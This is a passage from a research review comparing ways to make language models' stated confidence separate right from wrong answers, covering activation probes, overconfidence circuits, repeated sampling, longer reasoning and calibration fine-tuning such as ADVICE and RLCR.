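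Some of these leads are uncertain. A probe that reads the activations over a whole reasoning trace can pick up an answer or a probability that the model has already written in the trace. When Sarfati and colleagues removed such cases, the lead on GLM-4.5-Air held at 11 points, but the lead on GLM-4.7-Flash shrank to 5.5 and was no longer statistically significant. On NQ-Open, Qwen3-14B gave a usable confidence for only 72% of its answers, so the two AUROCs in that row are computed on partly different sets of answers.

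Probes also tend to beat token probability. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines a model as having hidden knowledge when an internal score ranks answers more accurately than any score computed from the model's outputs. On three models, a linear classifier on the activations measured on average 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, than the best scores based on token probabilities. In mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe on one set of problems and tested it on harder competition problems, where it reached an AUROC of 0.894, against 0.752 for token probability. On a copy of the model trained with reinforcement learning to improve both its answers and its confidence, the gap narrowed to 0.929 against 0.865.

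### Hard questions and wrong answers

As with fine-tuning, much of a probe's AUROC may come from recognizing hard questions. AUROC as usually computed hardly tests whether the probe can judge a particular answer, because nearly all the pairs it compares are answers to different questions. Qwen3-14B answered 1,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each and got about 73% of the answers right, which gives nearly 20 million pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The ten answers to one question can supply at most 25 of these pairs, or 25,000 over all the questions, so at least 99.8% of the pairs compare answers to different questions.

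*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* therefore also reports AUROC within questions, using only questions that the model answered correctly in some samples and incorrectly in others. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral, no better than counting how often each answer came up. Picking the sample with the highest probe score was about as accurate as taking a majority vote.

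This weakness matters less for filtering. A user who gets one answer to each question wants to know which answers to check, and recognizing hard questions serves that purpose well. But it takes less self-knowledge than recognizing that a particular answer is wrong. In the MMLU test, the researchers asked each question with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong option every time, the probe still gave that option an average confidence of 0.67. The model may contain little information about these stable misconceptions beyond what it already states.

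*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a different result for models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, the activations added little across questions to a baseline that included question difficulty. But they still separated right and wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty can't do because it is the same for both.

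The information that predicts a model's errors may not be specific to that model. Kapoor and colleagues found that another model's summary of the text predicted correctness about as well as a probe on the model's own activations. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) repeated the comparison on larger models by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict which of their own and each other's MMLU answers were right. Qwen, the stronger model, predicted the correctness of Llama's answers better than Llama did, so the predictor's strength mattered more than whether it had produced the answers.

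*Masked by Consensus* (2026) explains why such results don't rule out private information. Models often fail on the same questions, so a probe on a second model's activations can predict the first model's failures by learning when the second would fail. It may then perform as well as a probe on the first model's own activations, even if the first model has signals the second lacks. Detecting such signals requires looking at questions on which the models differ.

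### When a model forms its confidence

If the information is there, the next question is why the stated number leaves so much of it out. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind traced where the number comes from, mainly using the company's open model Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA. The model might work out its confidence only when it reaches the confidence question, or while finishing the answer and then retrieve the result later.

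A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point. Kumaran and colleagues focused on the line break right after the answer, which comes before the request for a rating. Adding a "high confidence" pattern to the activations there raised the confidence the model later stated, and adding a "low confidence" pattern lowered it. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. The same intervention had no effect at the position right after the line break, but it did at the colon just before the rating, where it worked best in layers 30 to 35.

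Kumaran and colleagues then copied the line-break activations from a question with low confidence into one with high confidence. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. They also blocked information from passing between certain positions. Stopping the colon from drawing directly on the question and answer had no more effect than a control. Stopping the colon from drawing on the line break changed the rating in about 21% of cases, and stopping the line break from drawing on the answer changed it in about 20%. The evidence favors retrieval, but effects of this size leave room for other routes, and they call retrieval the dominant pathway rather than the only one.

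This limits what rewording can do. A confidence question that comes after the answer can change only how the model turns the activations at the line break into a rating, not the activations themselves, which depend only on earlier text. This fits the finding that near-synonyms of the question have small effects. Prompts that make the model reason again, or that present its answer as the user's, aren't limited this way because they change the text the confidence depends on.

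The stored information includes more than token probability. The activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probability explained 10%. The additional information doesn't necessarily make stated confidence better at finding errors. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average token probability of its answers.

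### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that the model represents its likely accuracy but doesn't use it when stating confidence. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions. They trained one linear probe to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. On new questions, the probes for Qwen explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

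Each probe is a list of weights that defines a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions was below 0.04 in every layer.

Directions at right angles don't guarantee unrelated scores, however. If $h$ is the vector of activations and the two probes compute $w_a \cdot h$ and $w_c \cdot h$, then

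$$\text{Cov}(w_a \cdot h,\; w_c \cdot h) = w_a^{\top}\, \Sigma\, w_c,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This can be far from zero even when $w_a \cdot w_c = 0$, because activations tend to vary together. Miao and Ungar therefore ran further checks. They removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, and a probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power. The strongest correlation between any combinations of the two sets of directions was 0.40, and in most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. The two signals are weakly related, then, but not independent.

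Miao and Ungar compared the model's confidence and accuracy directions, taken as differences between average activations (for instance, on questions with high and low confidence) and not as the probe weights above. When they asked the model only for its confidence and told it not to solve the problem, the two directions had a cosine similarity of up to +0.26. When they asked for both confidence and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model treats the effort of solving a problem as a sign of confidence.

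The name may overstate what Miao and Ungar observed. The joint prompt asks for the confidence first, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The reversal must therefore come from the request for a solution, not the written solution. If taken literally, opposed directions would also suggest that wrong answers get higher confidence than right ones. Miao and Ungar report no AUROC, so they don't test this. Still, the wording alone produced a large change, which is more encouraging for prompting than the near-zero similarity is. This favors asking about confidence in a separate query.

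They also used the probe to correct the model's stated confidence. The probe estimates the model's accuracy on each question, and an intervention on the activations pushes the stated confidence toward that estimate. On mathematics problems, this cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama and from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral. The stated confidence can evidently reflect the information in the activations, but only with help from a probe trained on graded answers.

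### Components that inflate confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that produce high confidence in wrong answers. They tested two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, on three sets of factual questions. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. When a model gave a wrong answer high confidence, they replaced that answer in the conversation with the correct one and kept the cases in which confidence then fell. They then traced which connections inside the model accounted for the difference in confidence.

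Fewer than 0.6% of the connections accounted for most of the preference for high ratings. Keeping only the top 3,000 reproduced at least 70% of it, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79%. Most of the important components were in the middle and later layers, and largely the same ones appeared on all three sets of questions.

Most of the important components also stayed important when the question was reworded. Zhao and colleagues asked Qwen about its confidence in three other ways, such as "How certain are you that it is correct?" Of the ten most important components under the original wording, eight, seven and six respectively remained in the top ten. This fits the view that rewording leaves the source of overconfidence mostly in place, although they tested only close paraphrases, on one small model and one set of questions.

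A control experiment makes it harder to interpret the result as a failure to notice errors. Instead of the true answer, Zhao and colleagues substituted a plausible wrong answer or an unrelated phrase of similar length. The true answer lowered their measure of the preference for high ratings by 8.50, the plausible wrong answer by 7.71 and the unrelated phrase by 8.68. So these components respond to whether the answer is the one the model gave, and hardly at all to whether it is true.

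Weakening the components improved calibration greatly. On PopQA, the best setting cut Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.018. Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROC, but their Brier scores suggest that part of this gain came with a loss of separation. The setting with the lowest ECE had a Brier score of 0.161, while another setting with an ECE of 0.063 had a Brier score of 0.146. The answers were the same in both settings, so the uncertainty term of the Brier score was too. If calibration got better while the Brier score got worse, resolution must have fallen. The overconfidence circuit may therefore explain how high the model's confidence is better than it explains how that confidence ranks the answers.

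### Confidence that barely depends on the answer

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, blame overconfidence mainly on answer-independence, meaning that a model's confidence hardly depends on the answer it is rating. They sampled up to 30 answers to each question from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and recorded how likely the model was to choose each confidence level for each answer. They compared these distributions for every pair of answers to the same question, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Most values were close to 0, so confidence barely changed from one answer to another.

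This seems to conflict with the evidence that Gemma 3 draws its confidence from the answer. The conflict may arise because the two studies used different kinds of answers. Seo and colleagues compared answers that their model had produced, all of which it presumably found plausible. Zhao and colleagues inserted answers that their model hadn't given, and its confidence dropped sharply. Both results would follow if confidence depended on whether an answer looks like one the model would give, and little on whether it is right. The models also differ in size.

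ADVICE fine-tunes a model to rate right and wrong answers differently. Seo and colleagues took 4,000 TriviaQA questions, kept those the model answered correctly, and paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. The training rewards the model for giving the two answers different distributions of confidence, rating the right one higher by a set margin, and making the two confidences add up to 1. They compared ADVICE with a prompt that tells the model to consider its answer, an average over repeated samples, and ConfTuner, which trains on one graded answer per question. The table gives AUROCs averaged over Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

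| Method | TriviaQA (training domain) | MMLU (held out) | LogiQA (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stated confidence | 0.535 | 0.508 | 0.512 |
| Prompt to consider the answer | 0.555 | 0.510 | 0.507 |
| Repeated samples | 0.641 | 0.574 | 0.498 |
| ConfTuner | 0.764 | 0.682 | 0.630 |
| ADVICE | 0.764 | 0.659 | 0.583 |

Describing the supposed fault in the prompt and asking the model to correct it had almost no effect. Fine-tuning improved separation even on MMLU and LogiQA, a set of logic questions, although both methods used only trivia for training. This is good evidence that fine-tuning works better than this prompt, but not that it works better than prompts in general.

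The results give weaker support to the proposed cause, that stated confidence doesn't depend on the answer. As the probes show, a score that ignored the answer could still have a high AUROC if it were lower on hard questions. The plain stated confidence of these models was close to chance, so it reflected neither the difficulty of the question nor the quality of the answer. ConfTuner, which doesn't train the model to distinguish two answers to the same question, did as well as ADVICE on trivia and better on the held-out sets. Answer-independence probably explains why stated confidence can't be used to choose between rival answers, but not why it is so poor at filtering out wrong ones.

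### Confidence as willingness to commit

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) proposes that a model's stated confidence mainly reflects whether it is prepared to stand by its answer. In the experiment, the model first answers a question and rates its confidence, without being told what comes next. It then sees its answer again and decides whether to pass it on to a user or say "I don't know".

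Kumaran used the same ratings to compute two AUROCs, one for separating right answers from wrong ones and one for separating answers the model later passed on from those it withheld. The second was higher by 0.16 on average across 46 combinations of eight models, four test sets and different prompts and rating scales. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and several open reasoning models. When computed from token probability, the two AUROCs did not reliably differ. In the four models that answered without reasoning, token probability also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated percentages did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68.

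A gap alone doesn't establish the claim. If a model withheld every answer it had rated below 60%, its ratings would perfectly predict which answers it withheld, even if they had little to do with which answers were correct. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. In the models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision to withhold, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about the same as chance. If the remainder had contained further evidence about the answer, it should have predicted correctness too.

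This reasoning assumes that token probability measures the evidence, which is a weak assumption for models that reason before answering. On those models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did in four of the seven comparisons. The account still fits the effects of prompts well. An instruction to be cautious plausibly changes how readily a model commits to answers in general, which would shift its overall level of confidence more than the ranking of its answers by confidence.

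Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations just after the answer. A probe predicting whether the model would later withhold its answer reached an AUROC of 0.94, even though the model had not yet seen any mention of withholding answers. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, about the same as a combination of token probability and two forms of stated confidence. On this test, the probe found no more information about correctness in the activations than the outputs already contained. Stated confidence left out some of that information, but it was available from token probabilities without a probe.

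### Information that the model may not use

When probes do better than stated confidence, some of their advantage may come from the graded answers they are trained on. Activations record the topic of a question, among much else. If a model fails most chemistry questions, a probe can learn from the grades to score chemistry low. The model itself may contain no link between chemistry and failure, in which case a prompt would have no link to use. The gap between a probe and stated confidence may therefore overstate how much prompting could help. The gap is more relevant to fine-tuning, which can use the grades too.

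Kumaran and colleagues found direct evidence that a model can contain information it doesn't use. They could predict correctness from activations at positions such as the one right after the line break, where changing the activations had no effect on stated confidence. *Not One Belief* raises a further doubt about what correctness probes measure. The researchers trained a probe on the first answers of Qwen2.5-7B, froze it and applied it to the same questions after a user had replied. The probe's score moved with the answer the model kept, which suggests it was partly measuring commitment.

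Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, separated the detection of an error from its consequences. They gave four small Qwen and Llama models multi-step arithmetic problems and silently replaced an earlier result with a wrong one. They ran one of the models both with and without extended reasoning. A linear probe distinguished the altered problems from the originals with an AUROC above 0.98 in every case. It also detected kinds of error absent from its training, with AUROCs above 0.91.

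The same probe couldn't predict which altered problems the model would get wrong after solving the original version (AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53). Stated confidence didn't predict these errors either, because the models gave almost only the lowest or highest rating, and error rates were similar for both. When Goel and colleagues had a model recompute the wrong result, the probe detected an error far less often, but the final answers didn't improve accordingly.

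The experiment shows that detecting an error in the text is different from predicting failure. The activations may still contain information about failure, because Goel and colleagues trained the probe only to detect the altered results. A probe trained on the final outcomes might have predicted failure better. The AUROCs for failure are also imprecise, because the models solved only 23% to 31% of the original problems without extended reasoning, which left few cases that could count as failures caused by the alteration.

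A second experiment in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* provides the best evidence that a model can learn to state what a probe finds. The researchers had the probe score Qwen3-14B's own answers, replaced the confidence stated in each response with the probe's score, and fine-tuned the base version of the model on 10,000 of the edited responses. The AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.825 to 0.928 on TriviaQA and from 0.715 to 0.783 on average across the three held-out sets. Fine-tuning on the same kind of responses with the original confidence left in gave only 0.814 on TriviaQA and 0.723 on the held-out sets, so the gain came from the probe's scores and not from further training alone.

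For comparison, the researchers replaced the probe's scores with the share of sampled answers to each question that were right. These targets were closer to the model's true accuracy, yet the AUROC on the held-out sets was only 0.747. The researchers suggest that the probe's scores are easier to learn because they depend on information already in the activations, whereas a model can only memorize targets that depend on other information. This supports the idea that training partly teaches the model to express information it already has. But ConfTuner, which uses grades directly instead of a probe, reached 0.815 on the held-out sets.

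### The experiment that would decide

None of these studies fairly compares an improved prompt, a probe and fine-tuning. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* tests plain stated confidence, a probe and fine-tuned models on held-out sets, but its main comparison has no improved prompt. Its fine-tuned models also produce their own answers, so their AUROCs are measured on different sets of errors. Seo and colleagues include a prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning, but no probe.

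A decisive experiment would use a fixed set of answers from one model, with several answers to each question. A probe, a prompt and a fine-tuned copy of the model would each score every answer. Researchers would use the same graded answers from one domain, such as trivia, to train the probe and the copy and to choose the best of many prompts, including ones that ask for rival answers or further reasoning. They would then test all three methods on other domains, such as law and mathematics, and report AUROC both across questions and among answers to the same question. A second probe, trained on another model's activations as it reads the same answers, would show how much of the signal any capable model could find by reading them.

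If the prompt matched the probe and the fine-tuned copy on the held-out domains, prompting would have been enough to get the model's information about its errors. If the probe and the copy both clearly beat every prompt there, the model would have information that training could bring out but the prompts had not. If they beat the prompts only in the training domain, that would suggest they had learned from the grades which kinds of question the model fails. If all three stayed near 0.5 within questions, a developer would have little reason to expect any of them to pick the right answer from a model's own samples, however well they identified the hard questions.

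## Whether more samples, longer reasoning or stronger models make training unnecessary

Instead of training a model, a developer can have it answer each question several times, let it reason for longer before it states a confidence, or switch to a stronger model. These options use more computation per question, but none changes a model's weights or needs graded answers. If they separated right answers from wrong ones well enough, fine-tuning would be worthwhile only if it cost less.

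### What repeated answers reveal

In a single run, a model gives one answer and one confidence score, which is often one of a few high values. The share of $K$ repeated samples that give the same answer estimates $\pi$, the probability that the model will give that answer again. The typical error of this estimate is $\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)/K}$, or about 0.22 for five samples when $\pi$ is 0.6. The estimate doesn't require the model to describe its own uncertainty, and it helps find errors if right answers tend to have a higher $\pi$ than wrong ones.

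Xiong and colleagues found that changing the prompt had small and uneven effects on AUROC, but they got much larger gains from sampling. They had GPT-3.5 reason through each question five times and used the share of matching answers as the confidence score. They compared this with the confidence the model stated in one such run.

| Questions | AUROC, one stated confidence | AUROC, agreement among five samples |
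|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.548 | 0.927 |
| Business ethics | 0.560 | 0.790 |
| Professional law | 0.522 | 0.656 |
| Dates | 0.574 | 0.668 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no) | 0.598 | 0.608 |

The average rose by about 17 points, to 0.730. Paraphrasing the question for each run gave a lower average of 0.692, and adding misleading hints gave 0.696, so the gain came from repetition, not rewording. Some of the gain may reflect a change in the answers, because sampling scores the most frequent answer instead of the first. Increasing the number of samples from five to thirteen brought smaller and smaller improvements, while the computation required grew in proportion to the number of samples.

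The gain from sampling depends partly on how much the wrong answers vary. A mistake in a GSM8K calculation can lead to almost any number, so wrong answers seldom match. StrategyQA questions have only two possible answers, so any two wrong answers to a question match, and sampling added just one point. Other factors matter too, since sampling helped much more on the business ethics questions than on the law questions, though both have four options.

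Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, found that agreement among ten samples only very weakly separated right open-ended answers from wrong ones. Their questions tested academic knowledge, where a model's errors are probably more often consistent across samples than random. Open-ended answers also vary in wording, so measuring agreement requires deciding which ones mean the same thing.

*Semantic entropy* deals with the wording. It groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. If $p_j$ is the share of samples in group $j$, the entropy is

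$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j,$$

and a low value counts as high confidence. Suppose that six of ten samples give one answer. If the other four all give the same rival answer, $H$ is 0.97. If they give four different answers, $H$ is 1.77. Consistency is 0.6 in both cases, so entropy distinguishes patterns that simple agreement treats as equal.

### Mistakes that a model repeats

Neither consistency nor semantic entropy can detect an error that the model makes every time. Suppose that a share $s$ of its wrong answers come back in every sample. These errors have the highest possible agreement, so at best they tie with right answers. Even if agreement ranks every other pair correctly,

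$$\text{AUROC} \le (1-s) + \frac{s}{2} = 1 - \frac{s}{2}.$$

More samples estimate $\pi$ more precisely, but they don't lower it for a mistake that the model always makes.

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave TriviaQA questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, then drew three more answers to each. All three repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. By this formula, the AUROC of agreement couldn't exceed 0.78 for DeepSeek or 0.88 for Claude. The measured values were 0.765 and 0.790, so repeated errors explain nearly all of DeepSeek's shortfall from a perfect score.

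*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer whose meaning stays the same across fifteen further samples. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on these errors and 0.88 on other errors. Self-consistent errors were as common or more common in larger models.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* shows that a model's samples can often agree on a wrong answer. GPT-4.1 answered hard science questions from GPQA fifty times each. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its samples agreed, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Since the model's overall accuracy was also 48%, about seven in ten of its errors were in this high-agreement group. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate on the same questions, and 36% of its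 high-agreement answers were wrong. The data came from coursework by 53 students, who hadn't recorded the exact model versions, but in a smaller rerun with fixed versions, GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than GPT-4.1-mini without being more accurate.

### Reasoning for longer before stating a confidence

Extra computation can also go into one long response. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested this on DeepSeek R1-32B, an open reasoning model, with 270 questions from five test sets. The model gave its answer and confidence either immediately or after a fixed amount of reasoning. If it stopped reasoning early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. For comparison, they sampled ten short answers without reasoning, used another model to group them by meaning, and computed semantic entropy from the groups.

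| Method | Average tokens per question | Accuracy, facts | AUROC, facts | Accuracy, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 51% | 0.66 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence, 200 tokens of reasoning | 223 | 53% | 0.84 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 218 | 47% | 0.89 | 25% | 0.86 |

The clearest evidence that reasoning improves separation comes from factual questions, where AUROC rose by 18 points while accuracy barely changed. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as semantic entropy after about 200 tokens of reasoning on factual questions and 3,500 on mathematics. Across all questions, reasoning left average confidence near 95% for right answers but lowered it to about 80% for wrong ones.

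In mathematics, the two methods ranked very different sets of answers. Semantic entropy ranked answers produced without reasoning, and only a quarter of those were right. More than half of the reasoned answers were right, so a user might prefer them despite their lower AUROC.

Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden confidence to report and must first explore alternatives in writing. In support, they found that a separate model could recover similar confidence scores from the reasoning text alone. But a model's stated confidence can be poor even when its activations contain information about its errors, and probes have often found such information. The experiment is better evidence that reasoning makes uncertainty easier for the model to state.

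Long reasoning doesn't always make a model's confidence separate its right answers from its wrong ones well. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, tested six open reasoning models on medicine, finance, law, mathematics and general reasoning. The models could write up to 4,096 tokens per question, but their stated confidence had an average AUROC of only 0.603. A separate classifier, trained to predict correctness from the text of the reasoning, reached 0.672, the best of any method tested, so training still helped a little after long reasoning. The study left out repeated sampling because of the compute it requires.

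Other studies suggest that more reasoning can make a model more confident in its errors, although most measured how high confidence was, not whether it was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash judged how certain experts were about climate statements. Its overconfidence grew from 6 to 21 percentage points as its reasoning budget rose from zero to 384 tokens. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong at every depth of reasoning. On these questions, deeper reasoning raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. ECE equals average confidence when every answer is wrong, so the models became more confident in their wrong answers.

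Longer reasoning can make a model more confident in a wrong answer. In an example from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), the open model gpt-oss-20b was unsure at first about a factual question, made up details that supported one answer, and ended up confident in that answer, which was wrong. By contrast, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer reasoning went with lower confidence on tasks with several solutions. These changes would make confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones only if it rose more, or fell less, for wrong answers than for right ones.

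### Sampling from reasoning models

Reasoning also affects how well sampling works. Althoubi's experiment used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered every question eight times in both modes. For each question with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi computed the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers were the same. If $n$ answers are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular answer $a$, that chance is

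$$\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

With reasoning on, this measure was higher for both models on all five test sets. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one. The pattern held when the comparison included only problems with at least two errors both with and without reasoning. Reasoning therefore makes the remaining errors harder to detect by disagreement between samples, but it also leaves fewer errors. The share of questions that most samples got wrong fell from 37% to 14% on average.

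Del and colleagues measured how much extra samples add to stated confidence in three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. Their combined score is the unweighted average of the agreement among samples and the mean confidence stated with the most frequent answer. The table gives AUROCs averaged over models and tasks.

| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Other science and technology | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
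| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Two samples with the combined score did better on average than eight samples with either score alone. Part of the reason is that the combined score sorts questions mainly by whether the two answers agree, then uses stated confidence to order the questions within each group. With two samples, agreement is either 1 or 0.5, so a disagreement lowers the combined score by 0.25, as much as a drop of 50 percentage points in stated confidence would. Disagreement helps identify errors that vary between runs, and stated confidence can still lower the rank of some errors that don't.

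The averages combine very different results from individual tasks. On law, stated confidence reached only 0.594 even with eight samples, while agreement reached 0.668 and the combined score 0.681. Combining the two signals can also lower AUROC. When Xiong and colleagues weighted GPT-4's sampled answers by stated confidence, AUROC rose on five of six datasets but fell from 0.844 to 0.410 on GSM8K, leaving the average unchanged at 0.669.

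Del and colleagues also compared three ways of asking for confidence: a plain request, an instruction to check the reasoning first, and an instruction to reflect on certainty while reasoning. The best and worst differed by less than four points in mathematics and less than two in the other domains. Adding a second sample and combining the signals gained 13 points in mathematics and six in the other domains. A second sample therefore helped more than better wording, but it doubled the computation for each question.

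### Whether stronger models close the gap

On easy factual questions, some recent models separate their right answers from their wrong ones well with a single stated confidence score. In the TriviaQA experiment by Meyer and colleagues, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash. The seven small open models that Cacioli tested on trivia scored between 0.527 and 0.683. Stated confidence also beat three-sample agreement by 15 points for Claude and 19 for DeepSeek, the reverse of the result for GPT-3.5. Averaging the two brought no reliable benefit.

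These figures come from 99 questions per model and only eight or nine errors. With eight errors, each one determines an eighth of the AUROC, so moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower it by up to 0.125. The two stronger models lead the small ones by much more than that, but the test can't show which of the two is better.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) supports the view that strong models state useful confidence. Its accuracies and Brier scores imply a resolution of at least 0.079 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.062 for GPT-5.

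However, a stronger model's confidence isn't always better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) gave five OpenAI models invented patient descriptions and asked whether each patient's symptoms came from Alzheimer-type decline or depression. Thirty-six descriptions had a right answer, and each appeared in three prompt formats, for 108 trials per model.

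| Model | Accuracy | Errors | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 6 | 0.919 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 94.4% | 6 | 0.873 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.3% | 4 | 0.786 |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.3% | 31 | 0.644 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 0 | undefined |

GPT-4.1-nano had a higher AUROC than the larger GPT-4.1-mini and the newer GPT-5-nano. Most of the models made only four to six errors, so their exact order is unreliable, but GPT-5-nano made 31, which makes its low score harder to attribute to chance. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUROC is undefined.

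The same ceiling affects newer models. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on exam questions for medical specialists, and both made too few errors to measure how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. GPT-6 Luna made four errors in Spanish and four in English. Sending every answer with less than 90% confidence to a person would have caught seven of the eight, but the person would have had to check 82 answers.

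Models make enough errors on harder questions to measure the separation, and the results are less impressive. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on medical exam questions, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Agreement among eight samples had a median AUROC of 0.71. A more elaborate score reached 0.78 with four samples, partly by measuring how close the reasoning came in meaning to each possible answer. That score uses only the models' text, but its parameters are fitted to graded answers, so it still needs training data.

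In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models had to identify which of several answers a teenager had written. The correlation between stated confidence and correctness was only 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, which were more confident on average when they were wrong. The task is narrow and unusual, but these results suggest that even if a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on trivia, it may not do so on unfamiliar judgments.

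### Paying for each question or paying once

The gains from sampling and reasoning weaken the claim that good separation requires training, but they give little support to the claim that better wording is enough. GPT-3.5 gained more from plain repetition than from paraphrased questions, and the reasoning models gained more from a second run than from a different way of asking. Stronger models provide better evidence for prompting, since some separate right answers from wrong ones with a plain request in a single call. But so far the high AUROCs come from fairly easy tests with few errors.

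Whether sampling extra answers takes less compute than training depends on how many questions the model will answer. Steyvers and colleagues sampled 20,000 answers to train a model on a dataset such as MMLU-Pro. A developer who instead samples one extra answer per question reaches that number after 20,000 questions. Sampling takes less compute up to that point and somewhat beyond it, because fine-tuning also takes compute. Sampling also works for models that a developer can't fine-tune. With reasoning models, an extra answer can run to tens of thousands of tokens, which makes a single response from a trained model more attractive in heavy use.

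Extra computation can't always replace training, even when cost doesn't matter. Seo and colleagues found that repeated sampling separated right answers from wrong ones less well than fine-tuning did. Training on graded answers may also help with mistakes a model makes every time, although the probe on Qwen3-14B still gave such mistakes fairly high confidence.

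## When fine-tuning improves calibration but not separation

Fine-tuning, like prompting, can raise or lower a model's confidence without changing how that confidence ranks its answers. Several training methods have produced results close to this, including some that directly reward the model for good confidence.

### A reward for accurate confidence

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce prepared responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes higher-reward responses more likely. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the stated confidence doesn't affect it.

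Damani and colleagues changed this in 2025 with RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2.$$

The subtracted term is the Brier score of a single answer. At two levels of confidence, the rewards are as follows.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
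|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

Stating 0.9 instead of 0.5 gains the model 0.24 if it is right and costs it 0.56 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p^2 - (c - p)^2,$$

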